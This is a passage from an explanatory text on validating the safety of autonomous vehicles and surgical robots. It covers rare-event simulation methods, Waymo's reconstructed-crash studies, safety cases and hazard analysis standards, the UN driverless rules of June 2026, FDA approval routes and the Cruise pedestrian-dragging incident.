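Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything random in a run, and p(x) for its real probability. Let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the sum over all possible runs:

P = Σ I(x) p(x)

The developer chooses another distribution, q(x), that favours dangerous runs. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

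P = Σ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)

This is the average of I(x)p(x)/q(x) over runs drawn from q. The developer therefore draws n runs from q, weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), and divides the sum of the weights by n. If a pedestrian steps out in one of 100,000 real encounters but in one of ten simulated ones, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

In the ideal case, q makes the one-in-a-million failure happen in 10% of runs and every failure has the same weight, 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. Only the 10% then has to be estimated, with a relative error of

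√(0.9/(0.1n)) = 3/√n

The estimate's relative error falls to 10% after 900 runs, while plain simulation needs about 110,000 times as many. The 900 figure is a best case, because real weights vary and a few large ones can dominate the total.

A good q is hard to find without already knowing where the failures are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the cross-entropy method, which learns q in rounds. The developer runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, and fits a new q to them, weighting each one to correct for how it was drawn. The developer then draws the next batch from the new q and repeats the process until failures are common.

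A distribution fitted in this way can cover one kind of failure and miss another entirely. For example, a car's failure rate might be one in a million, with 20% of failures caused by pedestrians behind vans and 80% by low sun. If q produces many runs with pedestrians behind vans but none with low sun, the developer will estimate a rate of 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true value. The calculated error will be about 10% after 900 runs and will shrink with further runs while the estimate stays wrong, so the developer can't detect the mistake from the output.

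Giving low sun a tiny probability under q makes the method correct on average but barely helps in practice. If q produces a low-sun failure once in a million runs, a batch of 900 has less than a 0.1% chance of including one. If one did appear, it would have a weight of 0.8, and the estimate would jump to nearly 900 times the true rate. A common precaution is to draw some runs, say a tenth, from the real distribution, which keeps every weight at ten or below. This prevents wild estimates, but the 90 ordinary runs in a batch of 900 are still very unlikely to include a low-sun failure. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) also warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the probabilities from an accelerated test may mislead.

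### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing gives up on the rate and looks for the most likely way to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Here the program controls the car's surroundings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that works roughly as follows for a car approaching a crossing:

1. The program chooses a small disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or some noise in a sensor reading.
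2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the car respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether the car has crashed.
4. The program loses points for unlikely disturbances. If the run ends without a crash, it also loses points in proportion to the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian.
5. The program adjusts its choices and tries again, over thousands of runs.

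The penalty for missing a crash by a wide margin guides the program towards crashes before it has found any, and the penalty for unlikely disturbances discourages implausible ones, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a stopped car.

Adaptive stress testing comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, needed less computing than the earlier tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

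Finding a likely failure does not give the failure rate. The most likely crash might have a probability of one in a billion, while a million other crashes each have a probability of one in ten billion. Together, the others would happen once in 10,000 runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure. An engineer can fix that failure and search again, but the number of failures found depends on both how thoroughly the engineer searched and how dangerous the car is.

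### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, does estimate the rate. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. For a one-in-a-million crash, the steps might be:

1. Run 1,000 simulations with real frequencies and record how close each came to a crash.
2. Keep the closest 100. If they all passed within 8 metres, the chance of passing that close is about 0.1.
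3. Copy these 100 runs until there are 1,000 again, then change each copy slightly at random. Accept or reject each change so that the runs keep their real relative frequencies and stay within 8 metres.
4. Keep the closest 100 of the new runs, which might all have passed within 5 metres, and repeat.
5. Stop when the distance reaches zero, and multiply the probabilities.

Multilevel splitting with six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1, can estimate a failure probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, in about 6,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take roughly 32,000 runs in total. The actual number is higher because the copied runs resemble each other, but it is still a tiny fraction of the 10⁸ runs that plain random sampling would need for the same 10% error.

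The method needs a measure of danger that rises steadily as a run approaches failure. Distance works well for a car that brakes slightly late, but, like near-miss statistics, it works badly for a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian, because passing closer to detected pedestrians doesn't bring a run closer to a missed detection. The copies can also cluster around one kind of failure and miss the others. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems with several separate kinds of failure.

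| Method | Finds rare failures | Looks for the likeliest failure | Estimates a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random simulation | Only with very many runs | No | Yes |
| Falsification, a search for any failure | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Subset simulation | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method for estimating the failure rate also finds individual failures. The developer can then pick out the most likely of them, so one calculation gives all three results.

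### Learned traffic and generated crashes

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues combined learned attacks with importance sampling. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. Almost all driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. To estimate a crash rate from the tests, they used importance sampling to weight the results and correct for the added danger. They also put a real automated car on test tracks among simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have.

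More recently, researchers have tried to make simulated people behave more like real ones in the seconds before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates a crash in four stages: the driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, makes an emergency response and collides. In a comparison with real crashes, CrashSim reproduced the proportions of these stages more closely than competing generators. Its simulated drivers, like real ones, mostly responded by slowing down. The comparison covered reaction times, braking severity and 16 types of crash.

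This should make tests of how a car responds to human mistakes more realistic. But a generator can match the mix of human crashes without giving the number of crashes per mile, and human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Checking the simulator

A failure rate measured in simulation may not hold for a real car on real roads, so developers check how well the simulator matches reality. They replay recorded drives in it, or stage the same event on a track and in the simulator. Waymo, for example, tests whether performance with its simulated sensors matches performance with recorded sensor data.

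Such checks are most informative about ordinary conditions. If 1,000 matched runs gave the same result on the track and in simulation, the two could still disagree in up to 0.3% of cases (the 95% confidence bound from the rule of three). That is 3,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. Concentrating the matched runs on dangerous scenarios makes them much more informative, but the same limit applies within each scenario.

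Waymo combines evidence from simulation and driving. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company does not believe that either alone can support a confident decision to release.

### Replaying Chandler's fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used real fatal crashes as test scenarios. All the researchers worked for Waymo. They identified 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm, which knew neither the purpose of the study nor Waymo's involvement, reconstructed how each vehicle had moved. The researchers excluded crashes that involved motorcycles, lorries or vehicles with trailers, and those on roads with limits above 45 mph or in places without a suitable map, which left 72.

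Each simulation replaced one driver with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected action led to the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react.

Waymo's car obeys speed limits, so it might have reached the junction at a different time from the speeding human and missed the crash by luck. To prevent this in the responder simulations, the researchers adjusted the Waymo car's starting point so the vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They also assumed the other driver would do nothing to avoid the collision. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

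| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided the crash | Made it less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four that became less severe, an oncoming or crossing vehicle turned left in front of it. In the best of these, the impact speed fell from 39 mph to 13, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the car hit a motorcycle at 35 mph instead of 43, and the risk fell only from 48% to 37%. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) summarizes the study as showing that the software avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which the car was struck from behind, which groups the motorcycle crash with those avoided entirely.

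The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of safety, because the study did not test crashes that the software itself might cause. Many of the crashes it did test began when a person ran a red light, drifted out of lane or turned without a safe gap. Software that stays in its lane and stops at red lights will not repeat those mistakes, but it may make others, such as entering roadworks, that no human crash record would contain.

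The responder results are more useful, because human drivers will keep turning in front of driverless cars. But 32 successes in 39 simulations are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 67% to 91%, even if the reconstructions are perfect. Each reconstruction was also a single guess at what happened, based mostly on police records, and usually left out surrounding traffic. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, so the tests could not show what a rare bad reading would do. Some of the avoided crashes were near misses that a small change in timing might have turned into collisions.

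The choice of crashes also favours the machine. A crash entered the study only because the human drivers had failed to avoid it, so their success rate was zero by design. An attentive driver would have done much better. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran Waymo's software and NIEON, the company's model of an attentive driver, through 16 conflicts from the same city. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. This comparison is fairer, but a lead of two crashes in 16 is too small to settle which is better.

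### From phantom to patient

Surgical tests usually become more realistic in four stages. A phantom, such as a rubber suturing pad, allows many nearly identical trials but doesn't bleed. Organs removed from animals add tissue that stretches, tears and varies between animals. In a live animal, tissue also bleeds and moves with each breath. Trials on people add human anatomy and disease, and a surgeon has to stand ready to take over.

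Each stage of testing can expose failures that could not occur in the one before, so success at one stage does not establish how often the system will succeed at the next. Trials also often become fewer as they become more realistic. For example, the gallbladder robot SRT-H was tested on eight ex vivo organs, and the appendix robot on four live rabbits.

A simulator could supply more trials, but soft tissue is hard to model with equations. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* uses a video-generating neural network instead. The network takes a camera image and the robot's next 12 actions, and generates the 12 images that should follow. The policy receives the last image and outputs its next actions, and the cycle repeats. People or a second network then judge from the finished video whether the task succeeded.

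The main test used a suturing pad. The team trained three robot policies to two levels each and gave them four tasks, including picking up a needle and tying a knot. Each policy made ten attempts per task on the real robot and ten in the simulator from the same starting images. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72, so policies that did well in one tended to do well in the other. With only ten real attempts per task, even an ideal simulator would not have matched the real results perfectly, because of chance.

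But the simulator overestimated success rates by 14 percentage points on average. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. When the team left failed attempts out of the simulator's training data, the overestimate grew to 32.5 points.

For gallbladders, the team tested a version of SRT-H without wrist cameras on nine pig tissues, three for each of three tasks:

| Task | Successes on the real robot | Successes in the simulator |
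|---|---|---|
| Apply the first clip | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Apply the third clip | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cut the cystic duct | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The totals are close, but nine trials can't show that the simulator is accurate. Seven successes in nine are compatible with a true success rate from 40% to 97%. Even a simulator that always showed success would have agreed with the real robot on seven of the nine tissues. The totals also don't show whether the simulated and real cuts failed on the same tissue.

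The gallbladder simulator may also overestimate success because it was trained only on successes and recoveries. Leaving failures out of the suturing simulator's training data made its estimates much more optimistic. The gallbladder simulator may still help a team choose which policy to try on real tissue, which is its intended use, but it can't measure a bile duct injury rate of one in 1,000.

### Scenarios missing from the model

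A search can find only failures that its model can represent. If the simulation never includes a pedestrian lying in the road, no search algorithm will reveal that the car fails to detect one. More computing power makes the search more thorough but doesn't add new situations to the model.

The same limit applies to what the simulation counts as harm. Scanlon and colleagues scored each simulated crash by its first impact. That was reasonable for the crashes they studied, but it would have missed the dragging of the pedestrian in the Cruise accident. To find such a failure, a developer would have to continue the simulation after the impact.

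Road testing can reveal missing scenarios, and statistics can estimate how many remain. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use for species they have not yet seen, relies on types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ events recorded

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 conflicts and 20 types of conflict appear only once, about 0.2% of future conflicts will be of a type the developer hasn't seen. This estimate can help the developer decide whether to collect more data before release. It also gives a rough figure for the unknown dangerous scenarios that developers following ISO 21448 try to reduce.

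The estimate does not measure how harmful the new types of conflict will be. With one conflict every 1,000 miles, the fleet would meet a new type about every 500,000 miles. If one in 10,000 of those encounters killed someone, there would be one death every 5 billion miles. If one in 100 did, there would be one every 50 million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the events. New types will soon stop appearing if all encounters with pedestrians count as one type, but they may never stop if clothing, weather and lighting all define separate types. The estimate also relies on future driving resembling past driving, so the developer has to start it again when the fleet moves to a city with different roads.

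The count may miss some events. For example, a car that passes close to a pedestrian without detecting them may record an uneventful trip. Developers can look for such cases by having people or a separate detection system review randomly chosen recordings as well as those the car flagged.

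## Arguing the safety case

Road miles, simulations and animal trials each provide part of the evidence on whether a machine is safe enough. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, and the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require one from every manufacturer.

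### The parts of the argument

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver". The context specifies the roads, weather and software version the claim applies to, and the acceptance criterion that defines "acceptably safe". The developer then lists the hazards and makes a sub-claim about each one, for example that the car enters roadworks no more often than its budget allows. The developer splits each sub-claim into narrower ones until a test result, an inspection or a calculation can support each one directly.

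Developers must justify each step that splits a safety claim into smaller ones. The claim that a car is safe because it controls each of 40 hazards fails if there is a 41st, so the developer must also argue that the list is complete enough. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The tree makes a missing branch easier to spot, but an argument can be bad even when its diagram is neat.

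A doubt that could overturn a step is called a defeater. It can strike in three places:

| Target | Question | Example for the gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
| The claim (rebutting) | Is there evidence that the claim is false? | A video shows the robot aiming at the bile duct |
| The evidence (undermining) | Could the evidence be wrong? | The experts who labelled the ducts in the test images made mistakes |
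| The reasoning (undercutting) | Could the evidence be right and the claim still false? | The test patients were all thin, and fat hides the ducts |

The developer can answer a doubt with new evidence, a change to the machine or a narrower claim. Any doubt that remains belongs in the safety case as part of the residual risk.

### From "does not cut the wrong duct" to the evidence

The hypothetical budget for the gallbladder robot allowed three major injuries in 10,000 operations from mistaking the bile duct for the cystic duct. The claim "the robot does not cut the wrong duct" therefore becomes "the robot misidentifies and cuts the bile duct in no more than 3 of 10,000 operations". The context limits the claim to planned keyhole operations on adults, after a surgeon has exposed the ducts.

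Suppose the robot picks its target from ordinary camera images, and a separate checker can block the scissors. The checker uses near-infrared images and a dye that makes bile ducts glow. The argument might then run as follows:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks the wrong duct in no more than 3 of 1,000 operations | 1,000 supervised operations without a wrong choice | Surgeons kept difficult patients out of the trial |
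| The checker blocks at least 90% of wrong choices | 29 staged wrong choices, all blocked | Staged mistakes are easier to catch than real ones |
| The robot and the checker rarely fail together | Tests with fat, blood and inflammation | Thick fat hides the glow as well as the duct |
| The scissors close where the checker looked | Position of the scissors at every cut | The tissue moves between the check and the cut |

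The first number comes from the rule of three. The second is 29 because a checker that blocked only 90% of wrong choices would have less than a 5% chance of blocking 29 in a row. Multiplying 3 in 1,000 by the 10% that such a checker would miss gives 3 in 10,000.

Each of these two results has 95% confidence, so an argument that relies on both has only about 90% confidence. To reach 95% overall, the developer could raise each to 97.5%, which would take about 1,230 operations and 36 staged mistakes.

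The doubt about thick fat matters more. Suppose thick fat causes a fifth of the robot's wrong choices and prevents the checker from catching any of them. The checker then blocks 90% of the other four-fifths, or 72% of the total, and the injury rate rises from 3 to 8.4 in 10,000. The 29 staged mistakes would not reveal this unless some of them involved thick fat. One solution is to forbid the robot to cut whenever the checker can't detect the expected glow, but the robot would then leave more operations unfinished.

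### Two ways of finding hazards

A safety case can only cover hazards that somebody has listed, and the list should go beyond collisions. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, also includes harm to passengers from hard braking, doors, fire, electric shock, medical emergencies and assaults on board.

In the ISO 26262 hazard analysis, engineers ask how each of the car's functions could malfunction, combine each malfunction with a driving situation, and score the result. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability, meaning how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, from 1 to 3. Each scale also has a zero, for cases that need no safety level. The standard sets the safety level with a table, which gives the same result as adding the three scores. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the most demanding level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything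 lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Loss of braking in city traffic scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and, with nobody at the wheel, 3 for controllability. The total is 10, or ASIL D. A car that moves with a person beneath it also scores 3 for severity and 3 for controllability, but it scores only 1 for exposure because most drivers meet that situation less than once a year, so its total is 7, or ASIL A.

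That exposure scale makes more sense for private cars than for fleets. If a typical driver covers 10,000 miles a year and meets a situation once a century, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would meet it about 200 times a year. The risk per mile is the same, but the fleet's engineers can't dismiss the situation as one they will probably never face.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed, starts from control. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

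1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. For each unsafe command, work out what could cause it.

For the command "cut", the third step gives these results:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot does not give it when needed | The duct stays uncut, and the next pull on the gallbladder tears it |
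| The robot gives it when it is dangerous | The scissors close around the bile duct |
| The robot gives it too early, too late or out of order | The robot cuts the artery before placing both clips |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The scissors stop halfway through the artery, which bleeds |

In the fourth step, the analyst might find that the scissors close around the bile duct because an assistant moved the gallbladder after the last camera image, or because the checker's stop signal arrived too late. Neither cause requires a broken part, so STPA is better suited than fault-based analysis to machines that act on wrong information about their surroundings. But it does not estimate how often any of these events will happen, so the developer still needs rates from tests.

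### When nothing is broken

ISO 21448, the companion standard, covers hazards that arise even when a vehicle works as designed. It attributes them to a weakness in the design combined with a triggering condition. For example, a camera system may recognise pedestrians mainly by their upright shape. If someone crouches in the road to pick up a phone, the system fails to recognise them and the car does not brake.

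The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain, which the car has handled in tests | A crouching pedestrian, whom the car missed on the track |
| Unknown | An odd bicycle trailer that the car would avoid, though nobody has tried it | A costume that would hide a pedestrian from the car, though nobody has thought of it |

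Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or by excluding the conditions in which they occur from its operational design domain. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through road driving, varied simulations and reviews of recordings. The developer has to argue that the risk from both kinds is acceptably low. The argument about unknown scenarios can never be complete, even with a Good–Turing estimate.

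ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles. In surgery, a fogged lens could trigger the same kind of failure. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider it because that standard covers normal use as well as faults.

UL 4600 ties these analyses together by requiring a safety case. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, with Koopman as principal author, as a standard for products that operate without human supervision. It lists many topics the safety case must address, including maintenance, people outside the vehicle and jobs the driver used to do. A developer can leave out some topics by explaining why they don't apply. The standard also requires independent assessment and performance indicators for use after release. It sets no acceptable crash rate, so conforming to it shows that a developer has made a thorough argument, but someone must still judge whether the risk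 is acceptable.

Developers can use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for parts of a UL 4600 safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the parts about machine learning.

### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the forum voted twice on identical requirements because two treaties with different members govern vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, lists the second text as number 26.

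| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 agreement |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half the parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, Canada and China |
| Start | Around 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | When each country adopts it in its own law |
| Recognition | Approval in one country counts in the others | No mutual recognition |

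The manufacturer must run a safety management system, the procedures, people and records that control risk from development until after release. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". The manufacturer supports the case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and must show that its simulator is credible. Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests.

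These requirements build on existing law. In its 2022 rules, the European Union judged driverless systems too complex to assess by performance tests alone, so it also required a safety management system and documents showing that the driverless system was free from unreasonable risk.

The text requires a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human ...", as *Automated vehicles* quotes it. It describes this as "a general concept" and gives no number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal that lets manufacturers compare the car with a model driver, a list of good behaviours, or both, as long as they explain their choice. The proposal treats no approach as better than the others, so two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with very different evidence.

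Some of the behavioural rules are absolute. The draft that Sidley describes states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No finite number of tests can prove that a system meets this rule. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes another guidance proposal, which would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during its road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the automated system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. The same page describes a proposal to let assessors test the car both inside and outside its operational design domain.

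According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This is sensible for a technology that varies so much between companies, but it makes approval depend heavily on how well an official can judge a long technical argument, which few vehicle authorities have had much chance to practise.

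After release, manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars, and each car must store safety data. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes the draft's three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. It wants American reports to include miles driven as well. The drafting group left remote assistance, in which a person helps the car from elsewhere, for later versions.

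Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's 62 parties on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. More than one-fifth of them, or at least 13, would have to object to stop the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date roughly a month after the vote, but the treaty notice is the better authority.

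Even then, approval of a vehicle will not always permit driverless operation. In Britain, for example, the Automated Vehicles Act adds its own authorisation and licensing requirements, as Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*.

The rules also do not automatically take effect in the United States or China, whose robotaxi fleets together reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to The Straits Times. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country that can't adopt the 1998 text must explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into law, though it may influence American regulators. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on it.

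### How surgical robots reach hospitals

In the United States, the FDA does not generally ask makers of surgical robots for a safety case, although it has recommended one for infusion pumps since 2014. Manufacturers usually seek 510(k) clearance instead, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

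A device without a suitable predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low to moderate. The FDA decides which controls, such as specified tests, labelling and training, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Later devices can use the new one as their predicate. In 2024 the FDA used this route to authorise Versius, a surgeon-controlled robot from the British company CMR Surgical, for gallbladder removal.

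The manufacturer of an autonomous gallbladder robot could hardly claim equivalence to Versius or da Vinci, because the robot would make decisions that surgeons make when using those machines. It would probably need the De Novo route or, if the FDA judged it high-risk, full premarket approval, which usually requires more clinical evidence.

Even for simpler devices, comparing each new model with its predecessor can miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new robot were 20% more dangerous than its predicate, a difference too small for a trial to detect, the risk after five generations would be about 2.5 times the original.

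The trials are small. Medtronic enrolled 137 patients in its American study of Hugo, a surgeon-controlled robot for urological operations, according to Alleyne (2025), in *Medtronic’s ‘Hugo’ Surgical Robot Receives FDA Clearance for Urological Procedures*. A study of that size can measure a common complication reasonably well. If 10% of patients had one, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. Rare injuries are another matter:

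| True injury rate | Chance of at least one injury in 137 patients |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.3% | 34% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 2.2% | 95% |

If a gallbladder robot injured the bile duct in 0.3% of planned operations, three times as often as surgeons do, a trial of 137 patients would have about a two-in-three chance of recording no such injury. Recording none would still leave rates up to 2.2% plausible.

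Showing a difference between two methods takes far more patients. A randomised trial would need about 3,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference Mullens and colleagues found in rates of severe duct injury (0.72% against 0.23%). It would need about 23,500 in each group to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%.

A small trial is easier to defend when a surgeon makes every decision and the main question is whether the instruments respond properly. Hugo also had a long record abroad, where Alleyne notes that surgeons in more than 30 countries had used it for tens of thousands of operations. Experience on that scale can reveal rare injuries if hospitals look for and report them. An autonomous robot would have no such record when its maker first sought approval.

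Technical standards fill only part of this gap. IEC 80601-2-77 sets basic safety requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, including its electrical safety and movements. IEC 60601-4-1 offers guidance on medical equipment with some degree of autonomy, including how to describe which parts of a task the machine performs. Neither sets an acceptable rate of cutting the wrong duct, so the developer would have to set one and argue for it, much as in the fragment above.

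### Cruise's missing claim

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco braked, hit a pedestrian and stopped on top of her. It then dragged her while trying to pull over to the side of the road, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software did not identify them as part of a person.

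Pulling over is normally the right thing to do, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. A safety case for the taxi would have needed the hazard "the car moves with a person beneath it" and a claim such as "after a collision, the car stays still unless it has good evidence that nobody is underneath or touching it". That claim depends on three others:

1. The car detects every collision that could trap a person.
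2. It can tell whether a person may be trapped.
3. If it can't tell, it stays where it is and calls for help.

Cruise's design relied instead on the car classifying the collision correctly. An STPA analyst could have found the problem by asking when the command "pull over" would be dangerous and what could cause the car to give it then. For example, the car could lose track of a pedestrian at the moment of impact, when she drops out of view of most of its sensors. The ISO 26262 analysis might have listed the hazard too, but the low exposure score would have given it little priority.

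Driving more test miles would have been a poor way to discover this hazard. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, which gave it a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash. Yet if one such crash in ten killed someone, the hypothetical taxi budget would allow only one every 670 million miles, so Cruise's estimated rate is 7 to 67 times too high.

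A thorough analysis before the crash would have listed hundreds of unlikely situations, and nobody can know whether Cruise's engineers would have given this one enough attention. But people trapped under cars were a familiar danger long before driverless taxis, and keeping the car still when in doubt was a simple precaution. Cruise's recall did roughly that by installing software that kept the car stationary after more types of collision.

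Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* divides the causes of uncertainty about such systems into three layers: technical and human factors, management and operations, and governance and regulation. Cruise had problems in all three. Its staff showed officials video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits later that month, partly for withholding information. A safety case that relies on learning from incidents needs a claim, supported by evidence, that the company will report them fully.

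### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The strongest criticism of safety cases came from the investigation of a military aircraft accident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had led the preparation of a safety case for the fleet a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to document that belief, and left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong.

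*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) develops the objection that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence in favour and explain away the rest, a form of confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

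Independent review is one answer. Consumer Reports wants either NHTSA or independent experts to assess each safety case. It warns that American safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations", because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards. The Nimrod safety case did have an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly. Independent review helps only if the reviewers have the time and expertise to assess the case and the authority to reject it.

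Another answer is to build the search for defeaters, the reasons a claim might be false, into the case. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the developer lists the defeaters for each claim and becomes more confident as evidence rules them out. This is close to what Leveson wants, and it records which doubts remain.

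A team that doesn't look hard for doubts can still look good under this method. A developer who lists three doubts and answers them all seems to have done better than one who lists twenty and answers eighteen, though the longer list probably reflects a better understanding of the machine. Reviewers can guard against this by writing their own list of doubts before they read the developer's.

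## Placing a learned policy in the safety case

Engineers usually argue that software is safe by writing down what it must do and checking that the code does it. Nobody can check a learned policy that way, because its developers fitted it to examples. Its safety case depends on those examples, on tests, and on other parts of the machine that can stop a dangerous action.

### What a reviewer can no longer check

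For ordinary braking software, an engineer might write the requirement "brake if a pedestrian is in the car's path". A reviewer can find the lines of code that implement it, and a tester can run every branch of the program.

A learned policy has no written requirement for each behaviour. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note that machine-learning developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data. This leaves the correct response to rare events unspecified. For example, if no demonstration shows a bleeding artery, nothing specifies what a surgical robot should do about one.

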